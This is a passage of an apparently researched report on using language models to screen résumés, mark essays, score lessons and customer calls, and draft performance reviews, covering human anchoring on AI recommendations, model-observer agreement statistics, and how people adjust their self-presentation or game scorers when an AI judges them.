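Many employers have a person make the final choice, which should help if that person notices the model's mistakes. Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) with 528 people recruited online in the United States. They didn't specifically recruit hiring professionals.

For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified men. Two were White, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant. The fifth candidate was unqualified. Names and memberships of student and cultural groups indicated race. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two men of one race and one of the other.

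Participants made their first choice without AI, then three more with simulated AI recommendations. One set of recommendations favoured neither group, one was moderately biased and one included only members of one group. The researchers based the moderate bias on the behaviour of three real models. The analysis covered 1,526 choices across 16 occupations.

| Recommendations | How often they favoured White men | People chose mostly White men, high-paid jobs | People chose mostly White men, low-paid jobs |
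|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for White men | about 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against White men | about 25% | 25% | 23% |
| Only White men | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| No White men | 0% | 9% | 14% |

When the AI's recommendations were moderately biased, people reproduced the bias almost exactly, in either direction. For high-paid jobs, a moderate bias for White men gave each White candidate an 87.5% chance of selection and each of the others 62.5%, an impact ratio of 0.71. The ratio was close to 1 without recommendations and 0.58 when the AI recommended only White men.

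The study's design made it easy for participants to follow the AI's recommendations. The four main candidates were equally qualified, so participants could use the AI's choice to break a tie, and each participant saw too few recommendations to notice a pattern easily. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, and the researchers excluded choices that included him, so the results don't show that people would choose a clearly worse candidate because an AI recommended one. But real shortlists often include applicants who are hard to rank, and a bias that changes the outcome only in close cases can still exclude many people from one group.

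### What reduced the effect

Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Their choices went against racial stereotypes about 13 percentage points more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The test seemed to shift people's choices in general, but the analysis didn't find that it made them follow the AI less.

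Scepticism about the AI helped only in some cases. Among participants who said the recommendations weren't important to them, extreme bias changed choices by an average of only 4 points when it matched racial stereotypes, but by 49 points when it went against them. Perhaps people are better at spotting a bias they already know about. The analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

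In an experiment reported in *The application of AI in digital HRM* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2024), participants who looked up more information about AI-ranked applicants made better selections. Reminding participants of their responsibility or explaining the AI's possible shortcomings did not change that relationship.

### Teachers who see the AI's mark first

A marker who sees a model's score before deciding may anchor on it and give a score closer to the model's than they otherwise would. Suppose a lecturer would give an essay 75 but first sees a mark of 64 from a model that compresses the range of its marks. If the lecturer moves halfway towards the model's mark, the essay gets 69.5 and misses a First. The lecturer's mark would also agree more closely with the model's, which could make the model look more accurate than it is.

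Controlled experiments on teachers in this position seem to be lacking. The nearest evidence is from *PyEvalAI* (2025), which tested a system that marks university programming exercises in numerical mathematics. Tutors checked the AI's scores for 277 solutions, kept 182 (66%) and changed the rest, so they were clearly willing to overrule it. But no tutors marked the same work without seeing the AI's score, so anchoring could explain some of the 182 scores they kept.

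*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023), a randomised trial with academic reviewers, found no anchoring to the reviewers' own earlier scores. Some reviewers scored a paper that the researchers had made look weaker, then revised their scores after seeing a better version. Their revised scores were about the same as those of reviewers who saw only the better version. The better version gave them a clear reason to change their scores, whereas a teacher who sees a plausible AI mark may have no such reason.

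A similar trial would be easy to run with teachers. Half would see the AI's mark before marking each essay, and half would mark without it. Some of the AI's marks should be deliberately too high or too low, because otherwise teachers who saw them might agree more closely with the AI simply because it had helped them mark accurately.

### What a human decision can and cannot fix

A rule that a person must make the final decision doesn't ensure that anyone reviews the applicants whom the model rejected. If a model reduces 500 applicants to 20 and a recruiter chooses among those, the recruiter can't correct a mistaken rejection among the other 480. To protect them, the rule would have to cover the screening stage, for example by requiring a person to read a random sample of the rejected résumés.

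In the Washington experiment, people treated the groups about equally when they had no recommendations, which is a reason to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's. Wilson and colleagues didn't test whether people would stick to an initial choice after seeing a biased recommendation, so this safeguard is plausible but unproven. It also removes much of the time saving that led the employer to use a model.

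Employers can meet a legal duty of human oversight more easily on paper than in practice. How often reviewers overrule a model is a poor measure of whether they are doing their job, because a low rate could mean either that the model is accurate or that the reviewers accept whatever it recommends. Employers could find out which by occasionally inserting recommendations they know to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch. They would also need to compare selection rates after the human decision, since a model and a reviewer that each pass when tested separately may still make biased choices together.

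## Scoring conversations in classrooms, call centres and performance reviews

A lesson or a customer call depends on at least two people, so anyone who scores it has to decide how much of what happened was due to the teacher or the call-centre agent. The best evidence on whether models can do this comes from teaching, because researchers have collections of recorded lessons that trained observers have already rated.

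### How trained observers rate a lesson

Observers usually follow a published instrument. The preschool version of the Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS) has three domains: emotional support, classroom organisation and instructional support. Each domain has three or four dimensions, such as how far a teacher's feedback extends children's thinking. The observer rates every dimension from 1 to 7. Mathematical Quality of Instruction (MQI) covers the richness of the mathematics, the teacher's errors and the pupils' part in the reasoning. *Is ChatGPT a Good Teacher Coach?* (2023), an early test of a chatbot on lesson transcripts, used both instruments.

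Observers need a lot of training. In *I Code or AI Code* (Fong, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), eight people took a two-day course before rating lessons in Hong Kong kindergartens. Each then rated five videos alone, received individual feedback, discussed the scores with the trainer and repeated the exercise with five more. After that, two of them independently rated every video. A CLASS score is normally the average of four to seven observations of a classroom, because any teacher can teach poorly for 15 minutes.

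### GPT-5 in Hong Kong kindergartens

Fong and colleagues gave GPT-5 the CLASS manual and 16 transcripts with human scores, eight as worked examples and eight as practice with feedback. It then scored 71 more transcripts, each covering 15 to 20 minutes. People had typed the transcripts, so they contained no speech recognition errors.

GPT-5 and the observers reached a weighted kappa of 0.68, which meets the usual standard for CLASS, but the correlations within each domain were much lower.

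| Domain | Observers' average | GPT-5's average | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 5.5 | 4.7 | 0.41 |
| Classroom organisation | 5.1 | 5.1 | 0.12 |
| Instructional support | 2.9 | 3.2 | 0.20 |

The kappa is higher because it pools all ten dimensions, and some dimensions get much higher scores than others in almost every classroom. Observers gave an average of 7.0 for the absence of hostility and 2.4 for developing concepts. A scorer that has learned this pattern will agree with the observers quite well even if it can't tell a good lesson from a poor one.

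The published averages and spreads show how much this matters, assuming that the kappa used quadratic weights. If each teacher in the 71 lessons received GPT-5's scores for another teacher, the pooled kappa would still be about 0.58. A scorer that gave every lesson the observers' average for each dimension would reach about 0.82, higher than GPT-5, without distinguishing between teachers. The same calculation gives 0.65 for GPT-5's real scores, close to the reported 0.68.

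The human benchmark is also unclear. The observers' kappas ranged from 0.67 to 0.86, but these may be inflated in the same way. Fong and colleagues don't report how closely two observers agreed when ranking lessons on a single dimension. The correlations of 0.12 and 0.20 might look less bad compared with that figure.

Fong and colleagues expected the model to do best on instructional support, which depends most on what the teacher says. It seemed to do better on emotional support, but with only 71 observations, the difference between 0.41 and 0.20 could be due to chance. Ordinary classrooms would probably be harder to score, because the researchers excluded 83% of their videos, favouring those with clear sound and a single teacher.

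### Repeated scores and different models

The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence in Action in Latin America's Schools* (2026) says that AI observation of lessons in Peru can give results comparable to those of trained observers. The claim appears to rest on *Scaling Up Classroom Observation With Large Language Models* (Krasnow, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), which applied the Bank's own instrument, Teach, to 199 transcripts. The study tested whether versions of Google's Gemini agreed with a certified observer as closely as Teach requires of trained raters. Three of the six authors work for the World Bank, and two others have email addresses at the firm Swiftscore.

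Passing a test designed for human observers may show less than it seems to. CLASS, for example, treats scores within one point of each other as acceptable. If lessons' scores on a dimension follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8, a scorer that always gives the average will be within one point 79% of the time. A human trainee who had watched the lessons would be unlikely to give them all the average score, but a model might come close to doing so.

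*Validating AI-generated classroom observations* (2026) also used Teach and reached a less favourable conclusion. Eight models each scored 12 videos ten times on every element of the instrument. The scores varied substantially between runs, and agreement with experts was moderate at best. The models with the steadiest scores weren't necessarily the most accurate. Twelve videos are too few to rank the models, but enough to show that a model's score from a single run can be a poor predictor of its next score.

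The choice of model can matter even more. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) compares models' scores for quality of feedback, on a scale from 1 to 7. The human average was 4.2, while Llama 3.1 8B averaged 4.9 and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.9. If a school switched from the smaller model to the larger one, its teachers' scores would fall by about two points. Models fine-tuned on human ratings had averages close to the human one, but their scores varied far less, with standard deviations between 0.11 and 0.47, compared with 1.14 for the human scores.

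### What a transcript leaves out

Transcripts omit tone of voice, facial expressions and whether silent children were listening. They also omit good classroom management that involves no speech, such as when a teacher notices that two children have stopped paying attention and moves to stand beside them. These omissions could explain why GPT-5 gave lower scores than the observers for emotional support, because the observers could see warmth that the teacher didn't put into words. The observers may also have been too generous.

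Adding sound and video helps with some of this. In *Validating automated assessments of teaching effectiveness using multimodal data*, Fütterer, Hou and colleagues (2026) fitted models to human ratings of 92 German lessons on quadratic equations. Rivedal reports in *New research reveals whether AI can judge teaching as well as people* that scores from models using text and audio were more reliable than human scores on 11 of 18 measures, including classroom discussion and clarity. Two trained reviewers found the automated scores slightly more plausible overall but preferred the human ones for classroom management, such as how well teachers dealt with disruptions.

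The lack of video can't be the whole problem, though. Hardy (2025), in *Measuring Teaching with LLMs*, fitted models to expert ratings of American mathematics lessons. The models used only the transcripts, while the experts had watched the videos. The models' scores correlated with the experts' CLASS ratings at more than 0.65, and for MQI the correlation exceeded the average between human raters. A lesson's transcript therefore contains a good deal of information about how experts will rate it, but a general model working from instructions may not use that information as the experts do.

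### Whether the scores reflect pupils' learning

Hardy's lessons came from the National Center for Teacher Effectiveness (NCTE), which recorded 317 fourth- and fifth-grade teachers in four American school districts. Trained observers rated 1,762 lessons, and transcripts of 1,600 are available to researchers. The collection also has value-added scores, which estimate how much more or less a teacher's pupils learned in a year than expected from their earlier results and circumstances. Researchers can use these scores to test criterion validity.

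Agreement with observers can be misleading here too. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Using Language Models to Measure Instruction Quality* (2024) divided the lessons into 9,886 segments, and high MQI ratings were extremely rare. A model that rated nearly every segment low would usually match the observers, but it would miss the excellent teaching that other teachers might learn from.

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 general models rate NCTE transcripts on seven aspects of teaching. They compared the ratings with the experts' scores and with value-added scores, using Kendall's tau, which depends only on the order of the lessons. Leaving ties aside, it is

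$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Four lessons make six pairs. If the model's ratings and the pupils' learning agree on the order of four pairs and disagree on two, $\tau$ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. A negative value means that in most pairs, the lower-rated lesson came from the teacher whose pupils learned more.

The models' ratings agreed more with each other than with the experts' ratings, and were often negatively associated with pupils' learning. Models that matched the experts better did not predict learning better. Keeping only the cases where three models agreed often made the association with learning worse, which is another reason to distrust agreement between models as a sign of accuracy. Models built to reason at length did no better than ordinary versions of the same models.

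A weak link between ratings of part of one lesson and a year's learning was to be expected. The negative results are more surprising, but the 16 models don't provide independent evidence. They rated the same lessons in similar ways, so if the test set included some unusual teachers, this would skew most of the models' results in the same direction. Hardy and Kim report that their conclusions held after further checks for confounding. However, the lessons were all primary mathematics, and teachers of other subjects may show their skill differently.

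They also calculated that a school could remove about 15% of the error by choosing a better model or prompt. Much of the rest depended on the combination of model, question and lesson, so a model that works well on ten sample lessons might not work well on the eleventh.

Fitted models did somewhat better on this test. In Hardy's study, their scores taken together were related to value-added scores, but those for individual aspects of teaching were not reliably related to them. Further training could bring a model closer to the observers on one aspect while weakening the link between its scores and pupils' learning, perhaps because it was fitting the observers' quirks. In the German study, some automated scores were associated with higher mathematics results, some with lower results, and many with neither. Head teachers can't yet rely on any of these systems to predict which teachers' pupils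 will learn most.

### Scoring every customer call

Call centre supervisors have traditionally listened to a few of each agent's calls and filled in a checklist, which might cover whether the agent confirmed the caller's identity, solved the problem and was polite. Automated systems transcribe every call and use a model to fill in the checklist for each one.

Scoring more calls reduces the part that luck plays in an agent's average. If agents' true averages have a standard deviation of $A$, and the scores of one agent's calls have a standard deviation of $C$, the share of the variation in averages that reflects real differences between agents is

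$$\frac{A^2}{A^2+C^2/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of calls scored per agent. Suppose $A$ is 4 points and $C$ is 10. With four calls a month, the share is 0.39, so most of the difference between two agents' averages is luck. With 400 calls, it is 0.98.

Averaging scores over many calls does not remove an error that affects every call. Suppose the speech recogniser handles one agent's accent badly and this lowers the agent's score by 5 points per call. After 400 calls, the agent's average is still 5 points too low, and an agent of average ability would rank below about 89% of colleagues. The score would also look very dependable, because it would hardly change from month to month.

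Speech recognition errors on either side of a call can affect the agent's score. If the software mistranscribes the customer, a sensible reply may look irrelevant, so agents who serve a region with an unfamiliar accent could lose marks whatever their own accent. If it attributes the customer's angry words to the agent, the agent will seem rude. Audio models could add further errors by responding to loudness and lively delivery.

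Friendliness is especially hard to score. A program can count how often someone says "please" and "thank you", but this measures whether staff follow a script. A customer whose problem remains unsolved may find repeated thanks irritating. Scoring warmth from the voice instead comes close to inferring emotions, which EU law largely bans at work. The obvious check is to compare the scores with what customers say about the same calls, separately for staff with different accents.

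An employer should also ask a supplier how closely the model agrees with supervisors on each checklist item. Agents nearly always greet the caller and may rarely do some of the other things on the list, so a figure pooled across items could look impressive for the same reason the kappa in Hong Kong did.

### Why an exchange is harder to check than an essay

A second marker can read the same essay as the first, but someone who checks a model's score for a lesson from the transcript may agree with it because neither has the information that the transcript leaves out. The check needs someone who has watched the recording or was in the room, which costs much more. That is partly why studies of essays use thousands of scripts while some studies of lessons use 12 or 71.

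Spoken language isn't the main difficulty in scoring conversations. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*, Rubin and Grissom (2026) had six models score aspiring head teachers' written answers (49 words on average) and interview answers (253 words) about hiring staff. The better models, given detailed prompts, agreed closely with trained scorers. Scorers had to judge the reasoning and priorities in the answer itself, so the transcript contained nearly everything they needed.

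The other people in a lesson or a call affect the result. A teacher with a difficult class may be doing better work than a colleague with an easy one, and an agent who takes complaints will hear more anger than one who takes orders. If a call centre routes calls at random, these differences even out over time. Schools don't usually assign classes at random, so evaluators would need to observe the same teacher with several classes to separate the teacher's effect from the class's.

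Counterfactual tests are also harder to run on conversations than on essays. A researcher can change an essay's dialect and keep its argument, but changing what an agent says in the middle of a call makes the rest of the recording implausible, because the customer would have replied differently. Researchers can still change the agent's name in a transcript or re-record the same words in another accent, but neither test shows how customers would have treated a different agent.

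### Drafting a review and setting a rating

TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* reports a survey of 1,000 managers in which 33% had used AI to write feedback or prepare a performance review. A similar survey a year earlier found 41%, but it asked about drafting or revising reviews, so the decline may not be real. Neither figure measures how many managers let a model decide the rating.

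The difference matters because a manager can check a draft against what they know. If a manager has rated someone "good" and asks a model to turn five notes into a page of prose, the main risk is that the model adds claims the notes don't support. If the manager also asks for a rating, the model has to judge a year's work from those notes alone. An employee could then get a lower rating because their manager keeps poor notes.

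A model's draft can still influence a rating. A manager who hasn't decided on a rating may read that an employee "consistently meets expectations" and choose the one that fits. Managers would avoid this by settling the rating and their reasons before asking for a draft.

Some lawmakers want the same limit for teachers. *SB2909* (2026), a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would bar evaluators from using AI to set a score or rating for any part of a teacher's evaluation but allow it for administrative tasks. Some schools already use AI in evaluations without such a rule. Government Technology quotes Garrick, a school evaluator whose colleagues know that AI is used in evaluations but whose school has no policy on it. Rob Weil, who heads an AI training academy founded by the American Federation of Teachers, thinks it is too early to use AI to evaluate teachers.

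The evidence on lesson scores is a reason not to use them in evaluations, even if teachers find them useful for coaching. A teacher can safely ignore a bad suggestion about questioning technique, but not a low rating that affects pay or a contract.

### What employees consider fair

*Why Accuracy Alone Is Not Enough* (Jebaratnam, 2026) summarises a rapid review of nine studies, published between 2019 and 2025, of how employees see AI performance evaluation. The systems made evaluations more consistent and more predictive, but employees did not automatically trust them more or think them fairer. Their views depended more on whether they understood how the system reached a result, whether it used information relevant to the job, and whether they had a say in introducing it. Human oversight increased trust. Heavy surveillance often made employees feel less autonomous and less fairly treated,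 even when they accepted that the technology worked.

Jebaratnam gives no figures for the size of these effects, and nine studies are few for such a varied set of workplaces. In the claim about accuracy, "accurate" may only mean that the system predicts supervisors' ratings.

Employees' views matter because people who think an evaluation is unfair may leave or stop cooperating, but those views are poor evidence of whether it is fair. An employee can find an explanation convincing when the score really depended on something else, as happened with the audio models whose explanations rarely mentioned loudness. An employee whose accent lowers every call score may never find out, because employees usually see only their own results.

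### Rating pupils' soft skills

Some American schools want to report skills such as communication, collaboration and critical thinking alongside or instead of ordinary grades. The 74's *The schools turning to AI to rate students beyond standard grades* (2026) reports that the company Legend.org bought the Mastery Transcript Consortium, a group of 400 such schools, in July 2026. Legend.org is developing tools that would assess pupils' work, including recorded presentations. Its co-founder, Matt Sornson, mentioned models that can analyse tone of voice, posture and eye contact. The AI would assess the work first, and the teacher would decide the final grade.

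The only evidence for these tools so far is the company's description of what it plans to build. Educators and researchers are still developing the indicators for the skills, so no one can yet test the scores against an agreed measure.

Eye contact is a doubtful indicator of communication skill. A pupil may look away because of autism, shyness or a habit learned at home, or because they are reading from notes, and still explain the subject clearly. Posture and tone are also weak evidence of critical thinking, and a solo presentation can't show how well a pupil works with others. The teacher makes the final decision, but may find a score for "communication" harder to dispute than a mark for a wrong answer in mathematics.

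Before using such scores, a school could have several teachers rate the same presentations without seeing the AI's assessment, and ask classmates what they understood. If the pupils the AI rates highly aren't the ones their classmates understood best, the tool is measuring presentation style.

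## How people change their behaviour when a model judges them

A pupil who learns that software scores eye contact will look at the camera more, whether or not this helps anyone understand the presentation. A score may therefore stop being valid once people know how it works. People also respond to what they believe a model rewards, which can be quite different from what it does reward.

### The AI assessment effect

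*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found that people present themselves as more analytical when they believe an AI is judging them, a pattern it calls the AI assessment effect. The evidence comes from 12 studies with 13,342 participants, most of them from an online research panel.

In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. The researchers told half of them that an AI would assess how they approached a task, and the other half that a person would. Participants then rated statements such as "I would figure things out logically" from 1 to 7. The average was 6.00 in the AI group and 5.59 in the human group, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. At that difference, a random person from the AI group would rate themselves as more analytical than a random person from the human group about 62% of the time. The AI group also described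 themselves as less intuitive.

People also adjust their answers for human assessors, but less. In another study, participants described their approach to tasks. Those who were told nothing about an assessment averaged 5.42, those who expected a human assessor averaged 5.60, and those who expected an AI averaged 5.85.

Agreeing with a flattering statement is easy, so Goergen and colleagues also made people choose between qualities. To apply for a place in a research pool, 1,789 online workers ranked eight qualities, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical qualities add up to 10 if they take the top four places and 26 if they take the bottom four. Workers who expected an algorithm to judge them ranked the analytical qualities higher, with a median total of 16, compared with 18 for those who expected a person. Moving one analytical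 quality up past two intuitive ones would lower the total by the same amount. The effect was about half the size of the one in the college study.

Many employers say that an AI screens applicants but a person makes the final decision. When Goergen and colleagues described this arrangement to one group in the ranking task, the median total was 19, compared with 18 for AI alone and 20 for a person alone. Having a person make the final decision therefore roughly halved the shift.

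### Testing the belief behind the shift

Goergen and colleagues think the shift happens because people assume that AI values analytical qualities most. Participants in the college study expected this of the AI much more than of the human assessor. To test whether this belief causes the shift, the researchers tried to change the belief. Before the ranking task, one group had to write down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong. They then presented themselves no more analytically than people who expected a human assessor. In a further experiment, participants read that it was a mistake to think algorithms ignore emotion and intuition, and gave a reason why it was a mistake. They ranked the analytical qualities lower than the human-assessor group did.

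These experiments are good evidence that beliefs affect how people present themselves, but this particular belief may not be the whole explanation. In a pretest, the first exercise closed only about 55% of the gap between people's beliefs about the algorithm and about the human assessor, yet in the main study the shift in self-presentation disappeared. The exercise may also have made people unsure what to aim for. It led more people to drop out as well (196, compared with 27 and 28 in the other two groups), so those who stayed may not have been typical. The second exercise told people fairly directly what to think, so some may have given the ranking they thought the researchers wanted.

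### Who would be selected

Goergen and colleagues calculate that if an employer selected everyone scoring above 6 for an analytical approach, 27% of participants would be selected only if an AI assessed them. This seems to compare two sets of answers from the same people, given at least four days apart, and some people would cross the threshold on a second attempt whoever assessed them. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, assuming bell curves, puts that share at 17% to 20%. The total share of people scoring above 6 is a better guide to the AI's effect. On the same assumptions, it would be about 31% with a human assessor and 50% with an AI.

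An employer with a fixed number of places might still choose the same people. If every applicant sounds half a point more analytical, their ranking stays the same unless some adjust more than others. In a sample of 1,166 people chosen to match the US population, younger participants adjusted more, which could give them a slight advantage in jobs that call for analytical thinking. But age was the only one of more than a dozen characteristics with a statistically significant result, so this may be due to chance. Knowing more about AI made no detectable difference.

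### Real applicants and other kinds of work

The evidence from real applicants is weaker. Goergen and colleagues advertised the same event-planning job twice on the freelancing site Upwork, once with an AI assessor and once with a human one. The 278 applicants rated themselves from 1 (intuitive) to 7 (analytical). Their ratings averaged 4.41 with the AI assessor and 4.02 with the human one. The researchers couldn't assign freelancers to the two advertisements entirely at random, and the difference was only just statistically significant.

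Applicants also had to state on the form whether they were analytical or intuitive, and were instructed to convince the AI or the recruiter. An ordinary interview question about a difficult colleague gives a much weaker hint about which trait to show, so the shift may be smaller there. Avery and colleagues' recordings from the Monash field experiment could show whether the shift happens in spoken answers, since only some of those applicants expected an AI to judge them.

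In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write captions for 20 pictures, with a bonus for each caption ranked in the top 30%. People who expected ChatGPT to judge them wrote longer captions than those who expected a person (251 characters against 229) and spent less time on each. They pasted in text for 20% of captions, compared with 10% in the group that expected a person.

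Almog and colleagues conclude that, among captions of equal length, the AI judge lowered quality. But the choice of judge also affected length, so comparing captions of equal length leaves out part of the judge's effect. Without adjusting for length, human graders gave slightly higher marks to the captions written for ChatGPT, while ChatGPT gave them lower marks. The human graders' preference came from the pasted captions, which they marked higher. The experiment clearly shows that people worked differently when ChatGPT was the judge, but it doesn't show that their work was worse.

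In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks* (Abel, Dawi and colleagues, 2026), 1,491 volunteers wrote fundraising messages for a food charity. Those less committed to the cause spent 12% to 14% less time writing if they expected an AI to judge the message, while committed volunteers wrote for just as long. Volunteers thought the AI would be worse at recognising a good message, which explained about a quarter of the lost effort.

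This experiment partly supports Goergen and colleagues' account. About 38% of unpaid volunteers with human judges expected emotional language and anecdotes to matter most, compared with about 31% of those with an ordinary AI judge. Abel and colleagues told another group that the AI looked for sympathetic and relatable messages. The share in that group was about 52%, but these volunteers worked no harder. Correcting people's beliefs about what an AI rewards may change how they present themselves without making them think the AI is worth the effort.

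Warning people that software will check their text for AI use doesn't always change how they write. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), all the writers could use the same chatbot, but only some received this warning. The two groups did not differ on any measured feature of behaviour or style. Judges who compared pairs of texts still picked the warned writer's as the human one 54% of the time, so the warning may have had a small effect that the measurements missed. Avoiding detection is also a different aim from getting a high score, so the result may not apply to people whose work is scored by a model.

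### Padding and fine words in essay scoring

Long before language models, people found ways to raise essay scores without writing better essays. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020) reviews several demonstrations. One author concluded that length was the main predictor of scores on some college board exams. Others built a website that generated nonsense essays, including one that called aphasia, a language disorder, "man's greatest achievement". These essays got top marks from Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor. Researchers at ETS tested "shell" language, which sounds like part of an argument but adds nothing about the topic. In another study, researchers replaced words in essays and found that scores from ETS's e-rater engine changed too little.

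Newer scoring engines can still reward length, even when they contain a modern language model. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES* (Ravindran and Choi, 2025), repeating an entire response raised its score by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6. That system used a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

### What still affects a newer scorer

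Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested an automated scorer on a task in which students read about a workplace or study problem and explain in a few sentences what they would do. The scorer is meant to measure personal and professional skills such as collaboration, so spelling and style shouldn't count. Models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series identify relevant behaviour in each answer, and a regression fitted to human ratings converts the results into a score from 1 to 5. The researchers altered 545 answers in various ways and rescored them.

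| Change to the answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 |
| Scenario restated | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence about good conduct added | 3.28 |
| 30% of characters altered at random | 2.98 |
| 40% of characters altered at random | 2.24 |
| Reworded at about third-grade reading level | 2.89 |
| Reworded at first-year college reading level | 3.22 |
| Matched with another question on the same skill | 2.38 |
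| Matched with a question on a different skill | 1.69 |

Repetition lowered scores, and padding an answer by restating the scenario had almost no effect. The scorer also handled far more spelling errors than any real student would make. It was clearly better than the older engines, at least for this test.

The stock sentence raised the average by only 0.17 points, but it also narrowed the spread of scores. If the answers stayed in the same order, a weak answer gained about 0.3 points and a strong one almost nothing. The sentence was relevant to how the student would behave, so some credit may be reasonable, but a student could memorise it without being able to do what it describes.

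Walsh and Ivan conclude that vocabulary and sentence structure hardly matter, because answers up to six grade levels apart got similar scores. But across the full ten grade levels, the difference was 0.33 points, twice the effect of the stock sentence. The simplest versions were also the shortest, so they may have lost some content. GPT-5 mini reworded the answers, which might have given the new versions an advantage like the one Xu and colleagues found for résumés written with the evaluator's own model. There is little sign of such an advantage, since the versions at middle reading levels scored almost the same as the originals.

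Answers to the wrong question lost many marks, but they lost fewer if they were about the right skill. A memorised general answer about that skill could therefore earn some credit.

The researchers work for the company that runs the test, and they studied only this system. They made the same changes to every answer. People who care about their scores can try many approaches and learn from the results, so the scorer may be less robust against them than in this study.

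### How scoring weights affect learning

A small model from economics shows why irrelevant features matter even when they carry less weight than the skill itself. Suppose a pupil can put effort $x$ into substance, such as learning to argue well, and effort $y$ into surface, such as impressive vocabulary. The score is $0.6x+0.4y$. Each kind of effort gets harder the more of it the pupil does, with cost coefficients of 2 for substance and 0.5 for surface. The pupil chooses $x$ and $y$ to make the score minus the cost as large as possible:

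$$0.6x+0.4y-\frac{1}{2}\left(2x^2+0.5y^2\right)$$

Each extra unit of effort on substance adds 0.6 to the score at a marginal cost of $2x$, so substance is worth adding until $2x=0.6$, or $x=0.3$. Similarly, surface is worth adding until $0.5y=0.4$, or $y=0.8$. In general, each effort equals its weight divided by its cost coefficient. The pupil's score is $0.6\times0.3+0.4\times0.8$, or 0.50. Surface has only 40% of the weight but provides 64% of the score, because its cost coefficient is lower.

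| Weight on substance | Weight on surface | Substance learned | Surface effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 1.40 | 1.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Pupils learn least in the first row but get by far the highest scores. If a school moved from the second row to the third, its scores would fall even though its pupils would learn a third more. Rising scores after a school starts using a new scorer are therefore weak evidence that pupils are improving.

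In the same model, a pupil who finds surface effort harder gets a lower score for an equally good argument. Suppose another pupil is writing in a second language, so surface effort is twice as hard, with a coefficient of 1. With weights of 0.6 on substance and 0.4 on surface, this pupil chooses the same 0.3 of substance as the first but only 0.4 of surface, and scores 0.34 instead of 0.50. Halving the weight on surface to 0.2 cuts the gap by three quarters, from 0.16 to 0.04, because the weight affects both how much surface the pupils produce and how much it counts.

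If the second pupil finds it harder to improve the substance of the work, perhaps because a job leaves less time to study, the pupil learns less and the lower score is accurate, so a better scorer can't fix that inequality.

The model leaves out the limit on a pupil's time. A pupil who has only an evening to prepare and spends an hour of it on vocabulary has less time for the argument, so rewarding surface features would reduce learning even if the weight on substance stayed the same. The model also assumes that surface features are irrelevant to what the test is meant to measure, but in a language test, a wide vocabulary is part of what the score should measure.

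### Whether to tell people what counts

The case for secrecy is that people can't easily game a rule they don't know. *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2016) defines the "price of transparency" as the cost to a scoring system's designer when people know the rule and respond to it, divided by the cost when the rule is hidden. A price of 1.2 would mean that disclosure raises the designer's cost by 20%.

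Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, use another mathematical model to argue that firms often gain from disclosing their algorithms. Disclosure can even make a firm's predictions more accurate, because the firm can use it to direct people's effort towards the qualities it wants. They find that this can hold even if the hidden algorithm relied mostly on features that merely correlate with those qualities and take people almost no effort to improve.

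The people being scored may be worse off, though. If applicants for a fixed number of jobs all learn that polish counts and add the same amount, they do extra work without changing their ranking.

In the pupil's case above, the effect of disclosure depends on what the pupil believed before. On learning that the true weight of substance is 0.6, a pupil who had assumed 0.3 would double the effort put into it, and one who had assumed 0.9 would cut that effort by a third. The AI assessment effect suggests that when the weights are secret, people still tailor their answers to a guess about how they will be scored.

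The best experimental evidence for disclosure comes from job interviews. In *From Opacity to Transparency*, Lakhiwal, Liu and colleagues found that interviewees felt more stress and presented themselves more deceptively when an algorithm evaluated them. Explaining the evaluation brought both close to their levels with human evaluators. According to the University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?*, the explanation covered what the system analysed (facial expressions, sentiment and keywords) and the qualities it rated, such as teamwork and work style. If it left out which words or expressions earned marks, applicants could do little with it to game the system. The result supports explaining the process in general terms, but it may not apply to publishing the exact scoring rule.

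*Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces* (2024) found that different AI interfaces could increase or decrease both honest and deceptive self-presentation by applicants in video interviews.

Human evaluators in the Georgia study generally gave lower ratings to applicants who embellished, while the AI scored those applicants as highly as honest ones. But evaluators who saw the AI's scores anchored on them and discounted their own judgement. Interview reviewers, like résumé reviewers, should therefore record their own judgement before they see the AI's scores.

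Telling people their scores carries a different risk from telling them the criteria. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall*, found that people who saw badly wrong algorithmic scores of themselves changed their behaviour to match the scores. Similarly, a pupil who wrongly gets a low mark for reasoning might put less effort into it, and their later work would then seem to confirm the mark.

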